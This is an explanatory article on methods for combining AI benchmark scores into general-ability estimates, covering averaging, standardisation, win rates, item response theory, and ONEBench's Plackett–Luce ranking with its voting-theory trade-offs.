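# Combining scores from many AI benchmarks into estimates of general ability

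## Why scores from different benchmarks cannot simply be averaged

Researchers measure what an AI model can do by running it on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring a model's answers. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Hundreds of benchmarks now exist, covering mathematics, programming, translation, law, medicine, office work and many other areas. People who build, buy or regulate models mostly want a short summary that shows which of two models is more capable in general, how large the difference is, and how fast the best models are improving. Several research groups have therefore built methods that merge many benchmark results into a few numbers per model, often just one.

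All of these methods start from a score matrix, a table with models as rows and benchmarks or items as columns. The textbook chapter *Data*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats this table as the universal data structure of AI evaluation. Most cells in an item column hold a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one, while each cell in a benchmark column summarises many items.

Averaging a model's scores works well under the right conditions. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) estimated the ability of language models with a statistical method from educational testing and compared the estimates with average scores. On one dataset of online comments, the two measures had a correlation of 0.99 and ranked the models in the same order. Averaging therefore does little harm when every model has taken the same test under the same scoring rule,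 but published benchmark results rarely meet either condition.

### Units, difficulty and missing cells

Benchmarks report scores in different units. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes binary results (right or wrong), numeric ones such as BLEU, which measures how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one, and ordinal ones, where a judge prefers one answer to another. Evaluators often turn such preferences into Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts wins and losses into a number with no upper limit. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for nine benchmarks in October, the best score on one was 33% and the best on another was 1812 Elo, and an average of those two numbers would be meaningless.

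Even two percentages may not be comparable, because random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question and close to nothing on a test with free answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the usual correction on its page *Included benchmarks*. The correction rescales scores so that guessing earns zero. If s is the original score and g is the guessing score, the corrected score is (s − g)/(1 − g), so 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%.

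Benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so an average score depends on the benchmark as well as on the AI system (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025). A benchmark that is much too hard or too easy for a group of models cannot separate them at all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0%, although GPT-2 is much more capable. On WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, the far later o1 and o3 would both score near the top.

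Finally, most cells of the table are empty. Ho and colleagues assembled 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table of that size has 6,802 cells, so they had about 19% of it, even after dropping every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The gaps are also not random, because evaluators tend to run new models on new, hard benchmarks that many of the old models were never run on.

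Averaging goes wrong, for example, when model A has scores on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and model B has scores on the same medium benchmark and a hard one.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | – | 82.5% |
| Model B | – | 80% | 30% | 55% |

Model A's average is 27.5 points higher than model B's, but B scored higher on the only benchmark both models took. The averages mostly reflect which benchmarks each model took, and a hard one lowered B's average. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale of general ability, resolves such cases by estimating the difficulty of every benchmark together with the ability of every model.

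### Saturation, and why old and new benchmarks need links

Empty cells would matter less if everyone kept using the same benchmarks for decades, but models improve too fast for that. A benchmark saturates when the leading models all score close to the maximum and it can no longer distinguish them. The practical maximum can be below 100% because some items contain errors. According to Ho and colleagues, most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

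Changes at Artificial Analysis in 2026 illustrate how quickly benchmarks are replaced. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that in January the firm removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which developers regularly used in their marketing, from its main index. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, because models had saturated it. In October the firm replaced or removed several more benchmarks. It also cut CritPt v2, a set of research-level physics questions, from 70 questions to 40 by removing the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts.

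As a result, no single benchmark spans the range from the models of 2023 to those of 2026, so comparing them requires a chain of benchmarks. Models from the middle of the period have scores on both the old benchmarks and some newer ones, and those scores show how much harder the newer ones are. In the example above, A and B can be compared only through the medium benchmark.

A series of scores over time can break when an index changes and older models are not re-scored. Globaia, which runs a public chart of AI progress, used the Artificial Analysis index until November 2026 and then switched to Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models for the new version of its index, so Globaia could no longer use it to show progress since 2023.

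### Testing every model on everything

The most direct remedy is to fill the table. An evaluator picks a set of benchmarks, runs every model on all of them under the same conditions, and takes a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, with weights that add up to 1.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index works this way. Version 5 appeared on 27 October 2026. In the current version, 5.0.1, each of four categories carries a quarter of the weight, according to Artificial Analysis's documentation.

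| Category | Benchmark | Weight | What the score records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Elo rating on tasks from long business projects |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Share of objectives met in office software, with zero for breaking a guardrail |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Share of answers about long documents that meet every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Quality of changes to real open-source code, with zero for failing any blocking check |
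| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Success rate on command-line tasks |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Success rate on scientific research tasks |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Success rate on research-level physics questions |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Accuracy on knowledge questions (10%) and one minus the rate of made-up answers (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Accuracy on 1,000 very hard questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning |

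Eight of these nine benchmarks already yield fractions between 0 and 1. AA-Briefcase yields an Elo rating, which the firm converts with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000, setting results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which led this benchmark at the launch with a rating of 1812, would get 0.656 and so 9.8 of the 15 available points. The firm has since changed how it fits the ratings, which shifted the numbers but largely preserved the order. The divisor of 2000 is a convention. If it were 1500, the same rating would earn 13.1 points, and every gap between models on this benchmark would grow by a third.

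The weights are also a choice, and they can decide the order of the top models. At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Six models held first place on at least one of the nine benchmarks. Opus scored 46% on FrontierCode and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Astra scored 42% and 63%. If the firm had given the two benchmarks' combined 30% weight entirely to Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus would have gained about 2 points and Astra about 3.2, roughly enough to reverse the one-point lead.

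Artificial Analysis also publishes six indexes for particular professions. They are built largely from the same benchmarks, but the weights are based on how often each capability occurs in the profession's tasks. AutomationBench-AA counts for 5% of the legal index and 35% of the one for strategy and operations. Each of these weightings reflects a judgment about which work matters, and none is the correct one for general ability.

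A weighted average also assumes that a point is worth the same wherever a model earns it, which is not true across versions of an index. For example, users can set how much effort a model spends on an answer. Between its lowest and highest effort settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index and 29 on version 5. The spread for GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 10 points to 20. Because points from the two versions are not equivalent, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, and is meant to put models released years apart on one scale.

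Few organisations can afford to run every model on every benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting cost $10.04 per task of the index, and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $13.04. Once a model is withdrawn, its missing scores can no longer be measured.

### Standardising each column

Another common remedy leaves the gaps alone and tries to remove the differences in unit and difficulty. From each score one subtracts the mean of its column and divides by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

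z = (score − column mean)/(column standard deviation).

A z of 1 then means one standard deviation above the typical model, whether the column held percentages or Elo points.

Standardising assumes that the groups of models that took each benchmark were similarly strong. Suppose that, in the example, mostly old models took the easy benchmark and averaged 75, while only strong recent models took the hard one and averaged 40. The medium benchmark has a mean of 75, and all three have a standard deviation of 10. A's scores become +2 and −0.5, which average +0.75, and B's become +0.5 and −1, which average −0.25. A is still ahead because standardising removes the effect of question difficulty but makes each score depend on how strong the other models were.

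A fixed reference model can replace the column mean. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that forecast time series, divides each system's error on a task by a baseline system's error on the same task, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios, which is less sensitive to extreme values than the ordinary mean. A system whose errors on two tasks are 0.5 and 0.8 times the baseline's has a geometric mean of about 0.63, a 37% reduction in error. The choice of baseline does not affect the ranking of the systems as long as no ratio reaches the limits that *fev-bench* sets for extreme values, but the baseline needs a result on every task.

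### Counting wins

One can also discard the units altogether and count victories. The mean win rate of a model is the share of other models it beats on a benchmark, averaged over benchmarks:

mean win rate = average over benchmarks of (models beaten)/(other models tested).

The best-known user of this measure is HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford University. Its founding paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), left merging scores into a single number to future work and expressed doubt that any universal aggregation could satisfy all preferences. HELM's leaderboard nevertheless ranked models by their mean win rate over 16 core scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes this method and notes its similarity to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

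Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explain in *HELM Lite*, a slimmer version of the HELM benchmark, why they used mean win rate, which is based on how often a model outscores the others. The scenarios used different metrics, such as exact match for some tasks and BLEU for translation, and the team considered it dubious to average them. A win means the same thing under any metric. They acknowledge that a mean win rate can't be interpreted on its own, because it depends on which other models are in the comparison. It also ignores margins, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of forty points.

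*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stanford's newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, dropped this measure in 2025 and went back to mean scores. The leaderboard's makers objected that a model's result depends on which other models it is compared with, and that a small change in its score can move it past several of them.

One argument for using the mean win rate instead of the arithmetic mean is that it is harder to inflate by training on the benchmark's datasets. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top of a leaderboard, generously assuming that this training yields a perfect score on each one. For a typical model among 22 evaluated on the 57 subjects of MMLU, the number was 16 subjects under the arithmetic mean and 44.5 under the mean win rate. The second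 number is higher because a few large gains can raise an average, but a high win rate requires beating other models on nearly every subject.

When some scores are missing, however, counting wins has the same weakness as standardising. Suppose A beats every old model on the easy benchmark and 30% of its competitors on the medium one, for a mean of 65%, while B beats 70% on the medium benchmark and 20% of a strong field on the hard one, for a mean of 45%. A again ranks higher, even though B did better on the only benchmark they share.

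### Ranking, scale or profile

Methods for combining scores, whether simple or elaborate, differ in the kind of result they produce. Some only rank the models. Others place each model on a scale, so the distances between models are also meaningful. Others give each model a profile, with separate values for several abilities.

The usual way to compare two rankings is Kendall's tau. One takes every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. With C pairs in agreement, D in disagreement, and n models,

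τ = (C − D)/(n(n − 1)/2).

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four models form six pairs. If two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

A scale gives the distances between models as well as their order, so it is more sensitive than a ranking to the choice of benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the quality of AI models from benchmark scores to measure how fast prices fall at constant quality. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination, meaning that test material may have leaked into training data, barely changed the order of the models, and agreement with the original ranking was 0.998. But the distances between models did change, which changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of a fall of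 0.73.

The units of such a scale are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI sets its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score of 140 therefore means only that a model is halfway between those two on the scale.

Percentages make a poor scale because they run out at both ends. Many methods therefore convert a proportion p into a logit:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

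A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has 1.39, 95% has 2.94 and 99% has 4.60. In logits, the step from 95% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 80%. This makes sense because going from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of the remaining errors.

The logit leads directly to latent ability, a quantity that nobody observes and that one infers from a model's pattern of scores. In the simplest version of item response theory, the Rasch model that Truong and colleagues used, the chance p of a right answer depends only on the gap between the ability θ of the model and the difficulty d of the item:

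logit(p) = θ − d.

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says educational testers developed such models to compare students who had sat exams of different difficulty.

A profile keeps information that a single number throws away. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* follows language models on 18 separate scales. One of them, called Volume, is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person would need for a question. There, people defined the dimensions in advance. An algorithm can also derive them from the scores, most often by matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table by the product of two thin ones:

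score of model m on benchmark b ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uᵣvᵣ,

where the u's describe the model and the v's describe the benchmark. The smallest r that reproduces a table exactly is its matrix rank. Suppose one model scores 30 and 40 on two benchmarks, and another scores 60 on the first. If the matrix rank is 1, every row is a multiple of every other, and the second model's missing score must be 80. Real tables only come close to a low rank, but the saving is large. A table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks has 6,802 cells, and an approximation with one factor needs 217 numbers.

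The u's of a model are an example of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or a model so that similar things lie close together. A common measure of closeness for two such lists x and y is the cosine of the angle between them,

similarity = (x₁y₁ + … + xᵣyᵣ)/(length of x × length of y),

which is 1 when both point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

With enough factors one can reproduce any table perfectly, including its noise. To find out whether a method has picked up anything real, researchers hide some known scores, fit the method to the rest, and compare its predictions with what they hid:

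held-out error = average of |predicted score − actual score| over the hidden cells.

If the hidden scores are 70, 55 and 40 and the predictions are 66, 57 and 43, the held-out error averages 3 points. Extra factors nearly always improve the fit to the visible scores, but past a certain number they increase the held-out error.

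## ONEBench: pooling individual test items and ranking models from them

ONEBench compares models on single test items instead of whole benchmarks. Ghosh and colleagues, who published it in December 2024 and revised it in 2025, pool the items from existing benchmarks. They rank the models on each item, then estimate one strength per model from many thousands of these rankings. Each ranking includes only the models with a result on that item, so models don't all have to be run on every item, and new items and models can be added at any time.

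### What the pool contains

ONEBench-LLM, the pool for language models, uses results for 79 models from HELM and for the 100 most popular models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. It also includes 51,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where visitors read two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. ONEBench-LMM, the pool for models that accept images, uses results for 14 models from LMMs-Eval and 25 from VHELM, a version of HELM for images. An AI judge called Prometheus-2 supplied 610,000 of the image pool's pairwise comparisons. The language pool holds fewer than 100,000 items and the image pool fewer than a million. Users can search a pool for items on a topic and rank the models on those alone.

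ONEBench turns every result into a ranking so that it can combine results measured in different units. On a multiple-choice question, the models that answered correctly tie for first place and the others tie for second. On a translation, it ranks the models by BLEU score. An arena vote is already a ranking of two models.

Like HELM's mean win rate, ONEBench discards the margin by which one model beats another. Ghosh and colleagues accept this loss for two reasons. Scores are often badly calibrated, even within one metric, so the differences between them may mean little. Rankings also tend to carry over better to new settings. In earlier research on image recognition, accuracy changed from one test set to another, but the order of the models stayed stable.

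Ranking models only by which did better on each item loses little information when answers are marked right or wrong, because the size of a win can't vary on a single item. It loses more when answers are scored on a scale. For example, a model wins every comparison whether it translates each sentence slightly better than its rival or far better.

### From rankings to strengths

To merge the rankings, Ghosh and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, a formula for the probability of a ranking. Each AI model has a positive strength γ. The chance that it takes first place is its share of the total strength, the chance that another model then takes second place is that model's share of what remains, and so on down. For three models A, B and C,

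P(A first, B second, C third) = γA/(γA + γB + γC) × γB/(γB + γC).

With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, this ranking has a probability of 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. For only two models, the formula shrinks to

P(A beats B) = γA/(γA + γB),

which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025), Zermelo introduced it first, and Bradley and Terry later arrived at it independently. If θ stands for the logarithm of γ, the formula becomes logit(P) = θA − θB. This is the Rasch model again, with a rival in the place of the item's difficulty.

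In practice, Ghosh and colleagues split the rankings into pairs, which speeds up the calculation. A ranking of four models contains six pairs, and a ranking of 100 models without ties contains 4,950. They then look for the strengths that make the observed outcomes most probable, a procedure known as maximum likelihood. If W(A,B) is the number of times A beat B, these strengths maximise

the sum of W(A,B) × ln(γA/(γA + γB)) over all A and B.

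If there are only two models, A and B, and A won 30 of 40 comparisons, the fit gives A a 75% chance of winning, so A is three times as strong as B. With many models, the fit usually cannot reproduce every pair's win rate exactly, but it does match each model's total number of wins. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, uses the same formula and notes that a win against a strong opponent adds more to a fitted score than a win against a weak one, whereas both count equally in a win rate.

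Doubling every strength leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the logarithms θ have no natural zero. Ghosh and colleagues set the zero by giving a baseline model, typically a random guesser, a score of 0. A model with a score of 2 then has odds of about 7.4 to 1 (e² to 1) of beating the baseline on an item where their results differ.

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, shows that the strengths exist if and only if, within each group of models linked by comparisons, a chain of wins leads from every model to every other. For example, the condition holds if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. It fails if a model never loses, because a higher strength always fits the data better and the estimate grows without limit. If two groups of models share no items, each group has its own scale, and the data don't determine the distance between them.

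HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard both include MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and such overlaps can link the models tested on each. The random guesser can also link models, but only where it sometimes wins, which happens on multiple-choice questions and hardly ever on free-response ones.

Once the comparisons are well connected, the method needs fairly little data. If each item compares a random selection of k models out of M, the number of items sufficient for a good estimate grows in proportion to M × ln(M)/k. If the number of models doubles, a little more than twice as many items is enough.

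### How much each item counts

On a right-or-wrong item, only pairs with one right and one wrong answer have a winner. If R of n models answer correctly, the item yields

R × (n − R) pairs.

| Models right, out of 100 | Models wrong | Pairs with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Items that half the models solve therefore provide the most evidence for the ranking, and items that all or none of the models solve provide no evidence. Adding a set of research problems that no current model can solve would not change the ranking, however important the problems are.

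This weighting affects a model's place in the ranking less than it seems to. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) counts each tie as half a win for both models. Under that rule, a right answer earns n − R wins and R − 1 half-wins, while a wrong answer earns n − R − 1 half-wins. The difference is always n/2, so with 100 models a right answer is worth 50 more wins than a wrong one, whether the item is easy or hard.

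If every model has taken every item, each pair of models has the same number of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks models by their total wins, a known result that *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* restates for sports teams. So on complete right-or-wrong data, with each tie counted as half a win for each model, the fit and the plain average produce the same ranking. Dropping the ties can change the ranking somewhat, because pairs of models that often disagree then have more comparisons than pairs that mostly agree.

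Graded items carry more weight than right-or-wrong ones. If 100 models get 100 different BLEU scores on a translation, that item ranks 4,950 pairs of models, almost twice as many as a multiple-choice question that half the models get right. Large benchmarks also outweigh small ones. MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, hold about 84% of the items in the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks, according to the sizes listed by Ghosh and colleagues. The leaderboard's own average gives those two benchmarks a third of the weight. Pooling items therefore sets the weights implicitly, by how many questions the makers of each benchmark happened to write, rather than by explicit choice.

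### Tests against existing leaderboards

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on the four leaderboards that supply ONEBench's items. For each leaderboard, they scaled the numeric results to run from 0 to 1, ranked the models by mean score and treated this ranking as the ground truth. They then ranked the models with several methods and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each ranking agreed with the ground truth.

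One of the alternatives was Elo, which processes comparisons one at a time. Before each match it calculates an expected result E from the two ratings, and afterwards it adjusts the rating of each side:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. With K = 32, the winner of a match between equals gains 16 points. Another alternative was LMArena's method, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to all comparisons at once by maximum likelihood.

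The last two methods compared were voting rules. The Borda count gives a model 1 point for every model ranked below it on an item, and the Dowdall system gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) had proposed ranking AI systems by voting rules instead of mean scores in *Vote'n'Rank*, and Ghosh and colleagues followed their protocol for this part.

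| Leaderboard | ONEBench | LMArena's method | Elo | Borda | Dowdall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| VHELM | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| LMMs-Eval | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

If we ignore ties, two rankings with a Kendall's τ of τ put a share (1 − τ)/2 of model pairs in opposite orders. ONEBench and the mean score therefore disagree on about 0.5% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 6% on HELM, 10% on VHELM and 18% on LMMs-Eval.

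Elo's poor results are probably related to its sequential design. It was built for players whose performance changes over time, so recent matches count most. A language model's answers to a fixed set of items don't reflect such changes, and their order is arbitrary. Elo's tau also varied between repeated runs, by 0.13 on HELM, while the other methods gave nearly the same result each time.

The gap between ONEBench and LMArena's method is harder to explain. Plackett–Luce is the Bradley–Terry model once the rankings are split into pairs, so both methods estimate the same kind of strength with the same formula. Ghosh and colleagues attribute ONEBench's advantage to avoiding assumptions behind Elo that do not suit AI models. Because the formula is the same, however, the difference must come from how each implementation forms the pairs, handles ties and fits the strengths, and the comparison does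 not separate these factors.

The exact formula seems to matter little, at least when every model is compared with every other. *DashArena* (2026) compared eight models on 120 tasks that involved building interactive data dashboards. The models ranked in the same order under Bradley–Terry, Thurstone–Mosteller (a variant that uses a bell curve instead of the logistic one) and simple win rates.

Borda and Dowdall fall far behind on VHELM and LMMs-Eval, the two leaderboards with the most varied metrics and the most missing scores. The missing scores are a likely reason, because both rules award points by rank, and a rank is less informative when the number and quality of competing models change from item to item.

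#### Removing most of the data

ONEBench is meant for sparse data, so Ghosh and colleagues also deleted results at random, in steps up to 99%. One series removed whole items, and the other removed individual models' results on single items. Agreement with the leaderboards stayed stable until about 95% of the data was gone, which suggests that evaluators could cut costs by up to 95%.

Part of this stability comes from the size of the benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard has roughly 28,000 items, so keeping 5% still leaves 1,400 per model. A plain average over 1,400 random items has a standard error of at most 1.3 percentage points, so it would also rank most models correctly. Random deletion is also easier to handle than the non-random gaps in published results.

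#### The problem of the yardstick

The tests are partly circular because Ghosh and colleagues want to replace the mean score but measure success by agreement with it. They acknowledge this, call the procedure suboptimal and explain that there is no other ground truth for real data. A tau of 1 would mean that the new ranking adds nothing to the old one when the data are complete. At a tau of 0.64, the two rankings differ on almost a fifth of the pairs of models, but the tau does not show which ranking is wrong. The results are most useful as a check that the method gives sensible answers when averages are available, before anyone relies on it without them.

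To get around the problem, Ghosh and colleagues also simulated data in which the true order was known. They created 100 artificial systems with evenly spaced abilities, added random noise and drew 1,000 measurements, split equally between numeric, right-or-wrong and pairwise. At the widest spacing they tested, the better of two neighbouring systems won about 52.5% of direct comparisons, and ONEBench recovered the true order with a tau of 0.99, compared with 0.93 for LMArena's method and 0.85 for Elo. ONEBench still reached 0.95 with 95% of the measurements missing, and 0.89 with 99% missing.

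These results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The noise came from a Gumbel distribution, the distribution that leads to the Plackett–Luce formula. Each artificial system also had one fixed ability for every task, whereas real models can be strong in translation and weak in mathematics.

### Complete data: no gain over a plain average

If a fitted ranking is worth its complexity, the benefit should come from handling missing answers, and a comparison from May 2026 supports this. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) study how to predict a model's result on a full benchmark from a tenth of its questions. They used seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, chose the questions using 30 other models and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. Every model being ranked had answered every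 chosen question. They ranked the models once by their plain average on these questions and once with Plackett–Luce, fitted to pairs of right and wrong answers.

| How the questions were chosen | Tau, plain average | Tau, Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm that favours informative questions without overlap | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| The best of 10,000 random selections | 0.760 | 0.735 |

Plackett–Luce did slightly worse both times. The reference was again an average, this time over the full benchmark, which favors the plain average. Still, Bowyer and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model adds little to the raw scores when no data are missing. They also stress that their problem differed from ONEBench's because they could choose which questions each model took.

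*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a broader comparison. It applied 72 ranking rules, including Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce, item response theory, Elo and many voting systems, to 20 models. Each model had answered the 30 questions in each of four mathematics contests 80 times. On each contest, the average tau between the ranking by mean accuracy and the other 71 rankings was between 0.93 and 0.95, and 19 to 34 of them matched it exactly. The main outliers were a few voting rules and some methods that give hard questions extra weight, with a tau as low as 0.68.

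Using one attempt per question instead of 80 changed the rankings more than switching between most of the rules did. With one attempt, even the best rules reached a tau of only 0.78 to 0.86 on single contests when compared with the ranking from all attempts. Someone with complete results and a limited budget is likely to improve a ranking more by adding attempts or questions than by using a better formula.

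### When extra models change the order

Voting theory has long studied how to merge many rankings into one. Here, the test items are the voters and the AI models are the candidates. Ghosh and colleagues claim that the Plackett–Luce model has three properties from this theory. Anonymity means that all items count equally. Neutrality means that the names of the AI models don't affect the ranking. Independence from irrelevant alternatives means that the relative order of two AI models doesn't depend on which others are being ranked.

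The claim of independence needs a qualification, as an example with four models and three items shows. On two items, X ranks first, followed by Y and then two weaker models, Z1 and Z2. On the third, the order from best to worst is Y, Z1, Z2, X.

If the comparison includes only X and Y, X leads by winning two of three items. If it also includes Z1 and Z2, Y leads on every measure.

| | Places on the three items | Mean win rate | Plackett–Luce strength | Bradley–Terry strength (from pairs) |
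|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1, 4 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Y | 2, 2, 1 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Z1 | 3, 3, 2 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Z2 | 4, 4, 3 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The results of X against Y are the same as before, but the order has changed. Independence holds for the model's choice probabilities. Once the strengths are fixed, the chance that X ranks above Y is γX/(γX + γY), whichever other models are included. Independence fails for the fitted ranking because the strengths are estimated from data, which now include X's defeats by Z1 and Z2. A strong model would very rarely finish behind Z2, so the best-fitting strength for X drops. The fitted chance that X beats Y is then 0.23/(0.23 + 0.54), or 30%, although X beat Y on two items out of three.

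If Plackett–Luce described the models perfectly and data were plentiful, adding Z1 and Z2 would barely change the ratio between X and Y. It changes here because X is excellent on one kind of item and poor on another, which a single strength cannot represent. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) raises a similar objection to LMArena, whose formula gives each model one quality score for all users, even though users want different things from an answer.

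The reversal also requires graded results, missing results or discarded ties. If every model has a right-or-wrong result on every item and each tie counts as half a win for both models, the ranking is the same as ranking by average score, and adding new models cannot change the existing models' averages.

A practical remedy is to fix the comparison models in advance. *JP-TL-Bench* compares every new model with the same 20 anchor models, reuses the stored results among the anchors, and fits each new model separately. A new model's score therefore still depends on the choice of anchors, but not on the other new models.

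### Other properties from voting theory

The example also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the final ranking to follow the head-to-head majorities whenever they form a clear order. X beats each of the other three models on two of the three items, Y beats Z1 and Z2, and Z1 beats Z2, so the majority order is X, Y, Z1, Z2. The fitted ranking puts Y first because Y's wins over Z1 and Z2 are more one-sided than X's.

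Noothigattu and colleagues proved that such violations can occur in a broad class of models that includes Bradley–Terry. They estimated that, for random data on three competitors with a clear majority order, Bradley–Terry departs from that order in 16.6% of cases. Random data are not typical of benchmarks, so the figure mainly shows that violations can be common enough to matter.

Separability also fails. It requires that if A ranks above C in each of two datasets, A also ranks above C in the combined data. In a counterexample by Noothigattu and colleagues, A beats C by 6 to 4 in both datasets. In the first dataset, C also beats B by 100 to 1, and in the second, B also beats A by 100 to 1. Each dataset alone puts A above C. The combined ranking is C, B, A, because the strong evidence that C is better than B and B is better than A outweighs A's 12 to 8 record against C.

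Noothigattu and colleagues consider this behaviour sensible. A method that compares models through intermediaries has to let strong indirect evidence override weak direct evidence. But in a growing pool like ONEBench, this means adding a benchmark can reverse the order of two models, even when that order was the same in the old pool and in the new benchmark.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge both failures. To test separability, they randomly split each benchmark in half five times and found that whenever both halves ranked two models in the same order, the combined ranking did too. But random halves of one benchmark are very similar, whereas the counterexample depends on two datasets that compare different models. Splitting by source, with HELM in one half and the Open LLM Leaderboard in the other, would have been a harder test.

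Other results by Noothigattu and colleagues support this family of methods by showing that it has two properties without which a ranking method would be hard to defend. First, an additional win for A over B can never lower A or raise B relative to any other competitor. Second, if A wins more often than it loses against B and has a better record than B against every other competitor, the fit never places A below B.

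### Diversity against stability

The instability has a deeper source than the Plackett–Luce formula. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a classic result on elections, to AI evaluation. Take any rule that builds an overall ranking of three or more models from their rankings on several tasks, and that accepts every possible combination of rankings. According to the theorem, it cannot meet all of these conditions:

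- no single task dictates the result,
- a model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall,
- the order of two models does not depend on which others take part.

HELM's mean win rate meets the first two conditions, so it must fail the third. The same is true of the Bradley–Terry fit on complete rankings without ties, since it orders the models by total wins.

The theorem shows that reversals are possible without telling how common they are, so Zhang and Hardt measured them in 18 existing benchmarks. They defined diversity as the extent to which the tasks of a benchmark disagree about the order of the models. With n tasks and m models, one adds up each model's places over all tasks, and

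diversity = 1 − 12Σ/(n²(m³ − m)),

where Σ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Two tasks that rank three models identically give totals of 2, 4 and 6, so Σ is 8 and diversity is 0. If all the totals are equal, diversity is 1.

They then looked for the irrelevant change that would disturb the overall ranking most. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on the task but should not change their order there. For benchmarks that count wins, they added weaker models to the top 20%.

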